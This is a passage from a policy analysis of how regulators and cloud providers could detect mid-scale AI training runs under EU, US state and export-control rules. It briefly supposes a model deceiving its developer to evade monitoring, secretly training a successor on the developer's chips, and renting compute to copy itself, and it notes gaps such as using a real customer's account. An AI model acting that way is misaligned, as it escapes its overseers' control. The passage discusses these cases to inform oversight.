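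It would matter far more if the EU also counted the compute used to train the teacher. According to one law firm's commentary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines add the original model's FLOP to the total for a distilled model. If that is right, whether a student crosses the systemic-risk line depends largely on its teacher. A large student taught by R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would reach about 6.5 × 10^24 and stay below the line. A student taught by GPT-4 or anything larger would exceed it, even if training the student cost only a few thousand dollars. A cloud provider could not detect this from its usage records, which show how long the chips ran but not which model wrote the training data.

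### Modifying an existing model

In the EU, someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model usually becomes responsible for a new model, as its provider, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Orrick notes that their duties then cover only the modification.

The fine-tuned student does not come close. Suppose that its 32-billion-parameter base model was trained on 36 trillion tokens:

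original training: 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

one-third line: 6.9 × 10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The fine-tuning run takes about 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/2,400 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to fine-tune the model on 12 trillion tokens instead of 5 billion. That would take 1.6 million GPU-hours and cost about $4.5 million at the market average of $2.82 per GPU-hour. By comparison, training the large student from scratch would cost $4.2 million at the same rate.

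The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed thresholds for cases where the person modifying a model can't find out how much computing the original took. These are a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. The general-purpose threshold, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 70 times lower than the one calculated above, so a developer who doesn't know the original total may face a much stricter test than one who does. The fine-tuned student is still about 35 times below this lower threshold. The MedPsy project's main pipeline would be below it too, even counting the generation of its training data, since its roughly 8,250 GPU-hours amount to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization.

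The one-third rule also casts some doubt on the law firm's reading of distillation. If the teacher's training counted toward a modification, anyone who fine-tuned this base model on R1's answers would exceed the 2.3 × 10^24 line, however short the run. Yet according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who fine-tune models become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It seems unlikely that the Commission meant to include everyone who trains a small model on a larger one's answers, although it could still treat student models trained from scratch differently.

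The one-third rule doesn't apply when a company modifies its own model. Under the guidelines, Orrick explains, any later development by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model. An AI company could therefore fine-tune one of its existing models on a stronger model's answers, using any amount of computing, without having a new model to report to the Commission. It would still have to keep its existing paperwork up to date.

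California and New York have no one-third rule. They add the computing used for fine-tuning to the computing used for the base model. In the example above, the total for the fine-tuned student would be 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from the base model and still 14 times below the 10^26 threshold. Every fine-tuned version of an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would also be above the threshold. It is less clear whether the person who fine-tuned it would have legal duties. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. But the New York text defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model has not. On that wording, most people who fine-tune an open model would probably not be covered.

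### When the developer stays silent

No current law requires compute providers to report a customer's training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or license models developed by others are not frontier developers under RAISE. The Act also has no separate duties for companies that rent out chips. But in 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to report some training by foreign customers.

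In practice, a developer adds up its own FLOP, decides whether the total is above the threshold, and then reports it or doesn't. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK depend on figures supplied by developers. None of them has an independent technical way to verify a reported total or to check that developers have disclosed every run they should. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes these duties as falling on the developer once a run is complete. That is a fair description of the state laws, though the EU's notification can come earlier.

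Staying silent about a training run for any of the three reference students would generally be legal. The developer of the small or large student might have to publish a summary of its training data in the EU, but would not have to notify anyone that a run was under way. Even a provider with perfect records of the run would have no duty under these laws to pass them on.

A developer that exceeds a threshold and doesn't report it is breaking the law and risks a fine. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file the company statement. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Renting enough H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $200 million at the market average of $2.82 an hour, so a first fine would add only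 about 0.5% to that cost. A large company probably has more to fear from bad publicity. The EU's fines are a much stronger deterrent, at up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

The Commission's full enforcement powers began only in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now request information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines. These powers are much more useful against a developer that the Commission already suspects, or whose model is on the market for anyone to test, than for discovering a training run that nobody has told it about.

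Employees may be the best source of information about such a run. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. An early draft of New York's bill had similar protections, but the legislature dropped them before passing it in 2025, and the current law also lacks them. Members of the public who learn of a serious incident will be able to report it to the New York office.

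A small run could still come to an authority's attention if a frontier model started it without permission. RAISE requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. These incidents include a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model secretly trained a successor on its developer's chips, that could well meet this definition, regardless of the successor's size. The 72 hours begin only when the developer learns what happened, so the rule helps only if the developer monitors its machines closely enough to find out.

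## Checking customer identity and rented-capacity rules

When a developer has no duty to report a training run, or ignores the duty, the company that rents out the chips may be the only other party with a record of it. That record has limited use unless the company knows who its customer is. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require compute providers to find out. The United States proposed such a rule in 2024 but has not finished it. In November 2026 it introduced a different rule that pushes many data centers abroad, but none in the United States, to check who owns their customers.

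### Borrowing a method from banks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose rules for compute providers modeled on those for US banks. A bank must verify who its customers are and who ultimately owns them, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Compute providers would do the same for customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model.

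A provider would collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25%, and record each one's full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would then check these details against official registries and ask in general terms what the customer wanted the computing for.

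Egan and Heim suggest that the government define "high-risk" profiles and have providers report only the customers who match them. A customer might match if it is on a sanctions list, has strong ties to a country of concern, won't explain where its money comes from, or asks for far more computing than today's leading models need. Providers would keep the records on all other customers in case investigators needed them.

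The proposed starting threshold was roughly the computing used to train GPT-4. Training the large student would use about 10% of that, and training the small one less than 1%. Providers would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, so neither training run would trigger one. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. The large student's developer would be far below it despite spending several million dollars.

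Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme would miss some dangerous models. Some much smaller systems already raised concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks in 2023, but they thought checking everyone who trained a model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. As a compromise, they suggested a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for those near the frontier.

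The banking rules have had mixed results. Complying with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the reporting limit. Egan and Heim expect that some compute customers would also try to avoid a threshold, and they want providers to share information to detect this, though competition law may restrict such sharing.

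### The 2024 proposal

The US government first took up identity checks for cloud customers because of hacking. Foreign attackers were renting servers from American companies and quickly moving to new ones after an attack, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign customers in January 2021, in Executive Order 13984. Executive Order 14110 later added a reporting requirement for foreign customers' AI training. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, combined both requirements in a proposed rule on January 29, 2024.

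AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text of the proposed rule in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account. They would also have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, and keep these records for at least two years after the account closed. The remaining requirements would not have applied if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American.

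A provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The proposal required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, so providers would have had to check domestic customers too. They would not have had to report on those customers, so a US startup could have trained any of the three reference students, or a frontier model, without triggering a report.

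Foreign resellers, which buy computing from a US company and sell it on, would have had to run the same checks. A US provider would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed its failings. Without this requirement, the provider might have verified the reseller's identity without knowing who was using its chips.

Besides checking identities, a provider would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department about a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, the type of chip and the security arrangements. A run that a provider reported this way would have had all four degrees of visibility: recorded, identified, recognized and reported.

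A report filed within 15 days of the start of a run would often have arrived in time to act, since the small student's run takes 22 days and the large student's takes 60. When a customer went through a foreign reseller, however, the US provider had 30 days to file, and the small student's run could have finished by then. The fine-tuned student's run takes only three and a half days, so it could have finished before either deadline.

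It is less clear whether these runs would have counted, because the proposal set no FLOP threshold and left the technical conditions to later guidance from the department. Its general definition referred to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk. The small student, with 8 billion parameters, is probably too small for that definition. The fine-tuned student, with 32 billion, could have met it on size, despite needing far less computing. But the department could have set other technical conditions, and if it had adopted Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, all three students would have been exempt.

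A provider would also have had to report only what it knew. In the proposal's examples, the provider learns about the model from a contract, an investment or its own work on the training. No example has a provider detecting an undisclosed run from its own machines, although companies would have had to describe each year the tools they used to detect such runs.

Industry groups objected. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on businesses and users who value their privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale, and wanted the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984. Feldgoise and Dohmen, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks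 despite their limitations. They advised BIS to hold back the training reports until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt matching rules.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign that BIS has since finalized or formally withdrawn it. Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports, is no longer in force. The identity checks would be easier to revive because they are based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed himself.

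### The November 2026 rule

BIS has since approached rented computing through its controls on chip exports. US rules already prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on those chips in other countries. As demand fell in China, it rose in nearby countries such as Malaysia, where data centers sold computing to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

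BIS responded with "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", an interim final rule, which means it took effect before the public could comment. It has been in force since it was published in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026. The 60-day comment period ends on January 18, 2027, a federal holiday, which is probably why the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as January 19.

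Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips or transfers them abroad needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832.

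The November rule differs from the 2024 proposal in most respects:

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check customers | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip sellers and data centers outside the US |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies from China and other restricted countries |
| When the government is involved | A customer may train a large model | Restricted companies have access to more than 12 million TPP |
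| What the government receives | A report on the customer and the run | A license application |

The 12 million TPP threshold is based on capacity, so how long a restricted company uses the chips doesn't matter. The purpose doesn't matter either, except that data centers don't need a license for computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

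A data center can also need a license for chips it already has. If it starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips never move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and warns that they must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS hasn't defined "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. A run like the large student's could start and finish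 within those 90 days.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which are connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources and work together. An operator therefore has to consider its whole network when it counts chips. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found it unclear whether the operator must add together the chips that different restricted customers use. If it must, three unrelated Chinese companies with 256 H100s each would together exceed 12 million TPP, although each alone is far below that.

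### Who has to know what

Under the rule, a chip seller must obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to keep companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, the seller must treat this as a red flag. BIS then presumes that the seller knows about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead, so avoiding the question doesn't protect the seller. US export rules also count awareness that restricted use is highly likely as knowledge, so a seller may need a license even without proof of that use.

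A data center may also have to ask about its customers' customers. An unrestricted company might rent chips to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide a model to one. The license requirement covers both cases if the exporter has reason to know about them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centers and their customers may both need to change their contracts to get this information.

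A data center may learn who controls an account from an ownership check of this kind, but the rule doesn't require anyone to report a training run. BIS sees a license application if someone files one, and it expects companies to keep their KYC records and be able to produce them. The application would show how much computing the restricted companies wanted, but BIS would have to ask whether they planned to train a model with it.

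The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. These reports list the parties, product, quantity and TPP. Officials could use them to locate a cluster capable of training the large student, but not to learn who uses it after delivery.

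### Which runs exceed 12 million TPP

The threshold equals the computing power of just under 758 H100s. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach it. By the National Law Review's count, 334 Nvidia B200s are enough to exceed it.

| Reference run | H100s | Million TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned student | 8 | 0.13 | 1% |
| Small student | 256 | 4.1 | 34% |
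| Large student | 1,024 | 16.2 | 135% |
| Large student with half the utilization and twice the tokens, in 60 days | 4,096 | 64.8 | 540% |

If a restricted company trained the large student at a data center abroad, the chip supplier or the operator would need a license. Training the small student would not require one unless the operator also had to count other restricted customers. The MedPsy project's 240-chip cluster would also be below the licensing threshold.

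To compare this capacity threshold with thresholds on total training compute, an overseer has to assume how long the chips run. Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the peak speed at 16-bit precision:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

750,000 trillion × 40% utilization × 90 days ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A restricted company using the maximum amount for 90 days could therefore do slightly more computing than training the large student requires. Over a full year, it could do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The rule limits how quickly a company can train mid-scale models without a license, but not how large those models can eventually be.

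All of this applies only to restricted customers. A French startup could rent 1,024 H100s in Malaysia to train the large student for its own use, and those chips would not count toward the 12 million TPP. BIS designed the rule to keep computing power from China and other rivals. An overseer worried about dangerous models in general would learn little from the customer's nationality about which runs to examine.

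### The older 50% test

Small data centers may fall under a 2023 control that requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. In the November rule, BIS states that this phrase has always covered remote users too, if a restricted company is the only user or takes more than half of a data center's total computing. Chip exporters could reasonably have thought the phrase meant the company receiving the chips. BIS advises companies that have broken the 2023 control to report themselves.

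The 50% test can apply to runs well below 12 million TPP. In a data center with 500 H100s, a Chinese company that used 256 of them for the small student would have just over half the capacity. In a center with 100,000 H100s, the same customer would use about a quarter of 1%. For a single restricted customer, the 50% test is stricter than the 12 million TPP threshold only in data centers with fewer than about 1,500 H100s.

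### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 to control the spread of advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP (roughly 1,700 H100s) per customer per year without a license. The large student's 1,024 chips would have used 60% of that allowance.

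The new threshold is less than half the old one, and WilmerHale expects more companies to exceed it. But the two limits measure different things. The Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to a customer in a year, so a buyer's total could grow every year. The November rule counts the chips that restricted companies can use, including any that arrived earlier, so it controls rented computing better, provided that data centers know who their customers are.

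Companies have had little certainty in the meantime. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. At the same time, it warned that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies might need a license if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Kharon, a compliance company. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule, and Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in effect. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world but withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

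### Data centers inside the United States

Chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, so the new rule doesn't apply to them. The National Law Review bases this reading on the rule's wording, which refers to transfers within a "foreign country" and to the "foreign data center". A Chinese company that rented 1,024 H100s would therefore trigger the new license requirement in Malaysia but not in Texas. The 2024 proposal would have covered the Texas rental, because it applied to US cloud companies wherever their foreign customers used the chips.

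BIS has the most direct authority in the country that is left out, but its powers come from export law, and it is uncertain whether they cover rented computing at all. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court decided that BIS had exceeded its authority, the duty to check customers abroad could end along with the license requirement.

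### What providers ask for voluntarily

When BIS asked in 2021 how US cloud companies identified their customers, the responses showed no standard practice. Companies normally required an email address and a payment method. An email address is very weak evidence of identity, but a payment card is more useful because the bank that issued it has had to identify the cardholder. Investigators would still need to contact the bank to learn who that is.

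There is little public evidence on how large and small providers differ. Microsoft called for KYC checks on developers of powerful AI in 2023, and Egan and Heim thought that companies such as Amazon, Google and Oracle could easily afford them. Small providers have less money for compliance, as the Chamber of Commerce emphasized, so they probably check less unless someone requires it. The November rule may reduce this difference abroad, because even a small data center there now has to answer questions about its customers if it wants to buy more advanced chips.

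The size of the order may matter more than the size of the provider. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, and the provider may then run something like a KYC check to confirm that the customer can pay. The large student would cost somewhat less than that, but few customers could get 1,024 connected chips for two months in a tight market without talking to someone. The fine-tuned student needs eight chips and costs a few thousand dollars at most, so its developer could probably rent them with an email address and a card.

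Even in a negotiated deal, a provider has less reason than an overseer to find out who is behind a customer. A customer that pays in advance presents no credit risk, so the provider has no commercial reason to identify a shareholder with 25% of the company or to ask whether the customer is renting the chips for someone else.

### The same customer, a different job

Suppose two companies, both genuine businesses with known owners, each rent 256 H100s for 22 days. One trains the small student and the other runs a chatbot for its customers. Even the most thorough identity check gives the same result for both, because it examines the account holder, not the work.

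The November rule has this problem in two places where the type of work does matter. A data center can claim the exemption for recommender systems only if restricted companies use the computing for nothing else. And when an unrestricted company rents the chips, the exporter may need to find out whether that company is training a model for a Chinese company. In both cases the chip seller and the data center depend largely on what customers tell them. Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify such statements. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

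Identity checks are still useful for tracing a harmful model after an incident, and they can help a provider decide which customers to question. A new company with no clear source of funding that wants 1,000 chips deserves more attention than a university that has rented the same number for years. But a well-known AI company distilling a competitor's model would pass every check, and so would a respectable startup training a student model with a dangerous specialty.

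Egan and Heim also considered that an AI system might try to rent more computing power, for instance to make copies of itself, and they want providers to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This check could stop an AI system from opening an account under an invented name, but not from using a real customer's account.

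## Reading bills and usage records

An overseer also needs to know how a customer used the chips, because an identity check can't show whether the customer is training a model or running a chatbot. Every provider records how many chips each customer rented and for how long, for billing, and can use these records to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. Picking out a mid-scale training run is much harder, because many other customers rent similar numbers of chips for other purposes.

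### What providers record

To find out what data cloud providers hold, Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, and conducted six interviews with large and small providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses, login times | Always |
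| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Always |
| Cluster readings | Power use, network traffic between servers | Always, to keep the machines healthy |
| Chip-level readings | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Sometimes |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data, settings | Not normally |

Billing records are the most reliable of these. A customer can give a false name or address, but would find it very hard or impossible to change the hours the provider records. Providers bill on-demand machines by the second or hour, and reserved ones by the day or month. They also measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and some charge for it. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures and bills usage, but each has a strong reason to count accurately.

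Accelerators are also easy to attribute to one account. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a 2023 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Heim and Egan note that customers seldom share a chip.

Providers avoid looking at code and data unless the customer agrees, the law compels them or a machine needs repair. They already have most of the other records, and they share some of them with outside companies to prevent fraud or with authorities that make an enforceable request. They keep some kinds of records longer than others, and probably keep invoices longest because companies need them for their accounts. An investigator looking a year after a run may therefore find the chip-hours but not the readings from individual chips.

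### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

Heim and colleagues call the next step compute accounting, and describe two ways to do it. The theoretical estimate takes the chips and hours from the billing records and assumes a utilization. The empirical estimate replaces that assumption with measurements from the machines. The theoretical estimate gives these results for the three reference runs, if the customer rents H100s in the usual servers of eight:

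| | Fine-tuned student | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and time on the invoice | 1 for 3.5 days | 32 for 22 days | 128 for 60 days |
| Chip-hours | 672 | 135,168 | 1,474,560 |
| Charge | $1,900 to $4,000 | $380,000 to $800,000 | $4.2 million to $9 million |
| FLOP at 40% utilization | 9.6 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| FLOP at 100% utilization | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.3 × 10^24 |

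The invoice itself shows only the servers, the hours and the price.

The last row gives an upper limit, because no job can exceed a chip's peak speed. Even at 100% utilization, the large student's chips would perform only about half of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a provider could rule out a run of that size from the invoice alone. Some developers, however, do part of their training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. That would raise the maximum to just over 10^25, but only if every chip ran at full speed for two months, which doesn't happen.

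The estimate depends on its assumptions, and published examples can mislead. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the chip's 16-bit speed, those figures give 1.6 × 10^26, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. Heim and Egan's example of 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilization comes to almost exactly 10^26. An overseer who took 60,000 chips as the minimum for a 90-day run would wrongly dismiss a customer with 40,000.

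A provider can estimate how much computing was done from each chip's built-in count of executed instructions or from measurements of how much data moves through its memory. If neither is available, power readings help a little. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the computing done, so the provider would have to calibrate the readings for each type of chip.

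Measurements would also correct the compute total for a badly run job. This correction matters for runs near a legal threshold, but none of the reference runs is close enough to 10^25 or 10^26 for it to change the answer.

### Why the total is only a ceiling

Both methods measure an account's total hours, which the customer might spend on one training run, dozens of small experiments or a chatbot. The total can also include idle time, because the customer pays for reserved chips even when it isn't using them. The total is therefore the most that any single job on those machines could have used.

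A training run can use far less computing than an overseer would estimate from GPU-hours. The overseer would convert the MedPsy project's roughly 30,000 GPU-hours to 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 300 times what the fine-tuning step used. Larger developers also use much of their computing for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares spending on research computing with the cost of the final runs behind released models at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for the Chinese companies come from documents they published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Three companies is a small sample, but the finding fits MedPsy's accounts. Research budgets also exclude the chips that answer customers' questions, so final runs are an even smaller share of a developer's total computing.

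A ceiling is much more useful for ruling out a large training run than for detecting one. If an account's total is below a threshold, the customer can't have crossed it with a run on that provider's chips, but may also have used chips elsewhere. If the total is above the threshold, the customer may still have trained nothing. At 40% utilization, reaching 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, which a company running a chatbot on four eight-chip servers uses in three months. Flagging every account above 10^23 FLOP would therefore flag many companies that are only running chatbots.

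### How many customers rent this much

The number of other customers such a search would find depends on how many rent 8, 256 or 1,024 accelerators for days or weeks. Providers don't appear to publish those numbers, but we can make a rough calculation from the world's stock of chips. That stock had grown to the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

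Suppose that rentals of one particular size took up 1% of the world's stock, or 200,000 H100 equivalents:

| Size and length of rental | Customers at any one time | Rentals in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for 3.5 days | 25,000 | 2.6 million |
| 256 chips for 22 days | 780 | 13,000 |
| 1,024 chips for 60 days | 200 | 1,200 |

The 1% is an assumption, and the real share could easily be several times higher or lower. Epoch AI also compares chips by peak speed at 8-bit precision, so one newer chip counts as several H100s, and the stock includes chips that owners never rent out. Still, the table gives a rough idea of a regulator's workload. A regulator could ask a few questions about each of 1,200 rentals a year, but not about each of 2.6 million. For 13,000, it would need a sizable staff or a good way to narrow the list.

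Mid-scale rentals are also becoming less conspicuous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If customers' orders grow along with supply, more and more of them will be as large as a run of fixed size.

Cluster sizes show how much of a provider's business one such rental would be. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists clusters by owner as of July 2026. Its figures for private companies are estimates, and it leaves out cloud capacity that vendors don't disclose. CoreWeave had one cluster of 42,000 H200s, which are similar to H100s. The large student would use about 2.4% of that cluster, the small student 0.6% and the fine-tuned student 0.02%. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, had a cluster of 1,024 newer Nvidia Blackwell chips. If these were B200s,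 the large student would need about 450 of them, or 44% of the cluster. E2E's managers would surely know about a customer of that size, but CoreWeave's might not.

### When an order attracts attention

A new cloud account normally has quotas that limit how many machines of each type it can start. A customer who wants more has to ask, and a large enough request will reach a salesperson. In December 2023, Heim and Egan wrote that customers usually had to negotiate with the provider to get more than about 512 accelerators.

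By that standard, eight chips attract no attention. An order for 256 doesn't meet the standard either, but in the tight market of 2026 the buyer would probably have to talk to someone to find the chips. A provider that lets the customer pay afterwards would also want to check the customer's credit before extending several hundred thousand dollars. These are ordinary conversations about money and delivery dates, and if the table is roughly right, hundreds of customers have them. For an order of 1,024 chips, the provider has to set aside 128 servers and agree on how to connect them, so at least one employee is likely to know the customer by name and have some idea of the project.

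A reasonable guess, therefore, is that an order stands out by itself at somewhere between 500 and 1,000 H100s. The small student is below that range and the large student is just above it. The range is lower at a small provider and depends on the chip. For example, 450 B200s could supply the same computing for the large student, and that is fewer than 512 chips. An overseer using a rule of thumb like Heim and Egan's should therefore count computing power instead of chips, as the TPP measure does.

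Size also stops being a signal when a customer is so big that training the large student would barely change its bill. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of computing capacity in OpenAI's contracts, much of it not yet built. The large student's 1,024 H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is roughly 1/18,000 of that capacity.

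Even when an order attracts attention, the provider may not record what the order was for. A salesperson may hear that the customer plans to train a model and never write it down, so nobody could find the run later by searching the records.

### How providers catch cryptocurrency miners

Cloud companies already look for unwanted cryptocurrency mining. Mining earns new coins by doing large amounts of calculation, and attackers who break into a cloud account often mine at the owner's expense. Detecting this mining is the nearest working precedent for spotting a training run that shouldn't be there.

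AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a typical case, which began on November 2, 2025. Attackers with stolen passwords or keys logged in to several customers' accounts, checked how many machines each quota allowed and had miners running within ten minutes. They set up groups that could each grow from 20 to 999 machines, some with chips meant for AI work, and then used up the remaining quota.

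AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found the campaign by noticing logins from an unusual network and location, commands that the accounts' owners didn't normally use, and connections from the machines to internet addresses known for mining. Its engineers also noticed the same techniques in several accounts. The company says it alerted customers quickly but doesn't say how long it took, and its article promotes the product that flagged the activity. The article is good evidence of which signals work, but not of how many miners go unnoticed.

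Bills can also reveal unusual computing, but more slowly. Google Cloud warns customers that an attack can make their bill much larger than expected, and advises them to set alerts for sudden cost increases. It also suggests labeling projects that do heavy computing for legitimate reasons, so that staff can tell them from an attack. This is sensible advice for catching cryptocurrency miners, but it makes cost alerts least useful in the projects where an extra training run would be hardest to notice.

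Google is confident enough in its detection that Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* offers customers up to $1 million in credits a year if it misses an attack. Customers must have followed Google's security advice and must apply within 30 days of the start of the attack. Google looks for leaked passwords, long-unused accounts that suddenly become active, connections to known mining addresses, and traces of mining programs in a machine's memory. Searching memory goes further than reading usage records, and the program excludes confidential machines, which are built to prevent the provider from seeing inside them.

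These methods would work fairly well against someone who trained a student on a stolen account. At the market average of $2.82 an hour, the fine-tuned student's eight chips would add about $540 a day to the owner's bill, and the small student's 256 chips would add about $17,000. A small business would notice either increase. An AI company that spends $100,000 a day might dismiss an extra $540 as normal variation, but it would probably question an extra $17,000.

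Checks on bills, logins and usage would not work against a customer who pays for its own chips and uses them steadily. Nobody has stolen a password, the logins come from the usual place, and the bill is what the customer agreed to. A sudden jump in use is also easy to explain if the customer has just reserved more machines. Google can still catch paying customers who mine cryptocurrency, which its terms forbid, because mining programs are recognizable and connect to known addresses. Training a student model is harder to recognize because its developer uses much the same software as every other AI company, and a list of forbidden addresses would not help.

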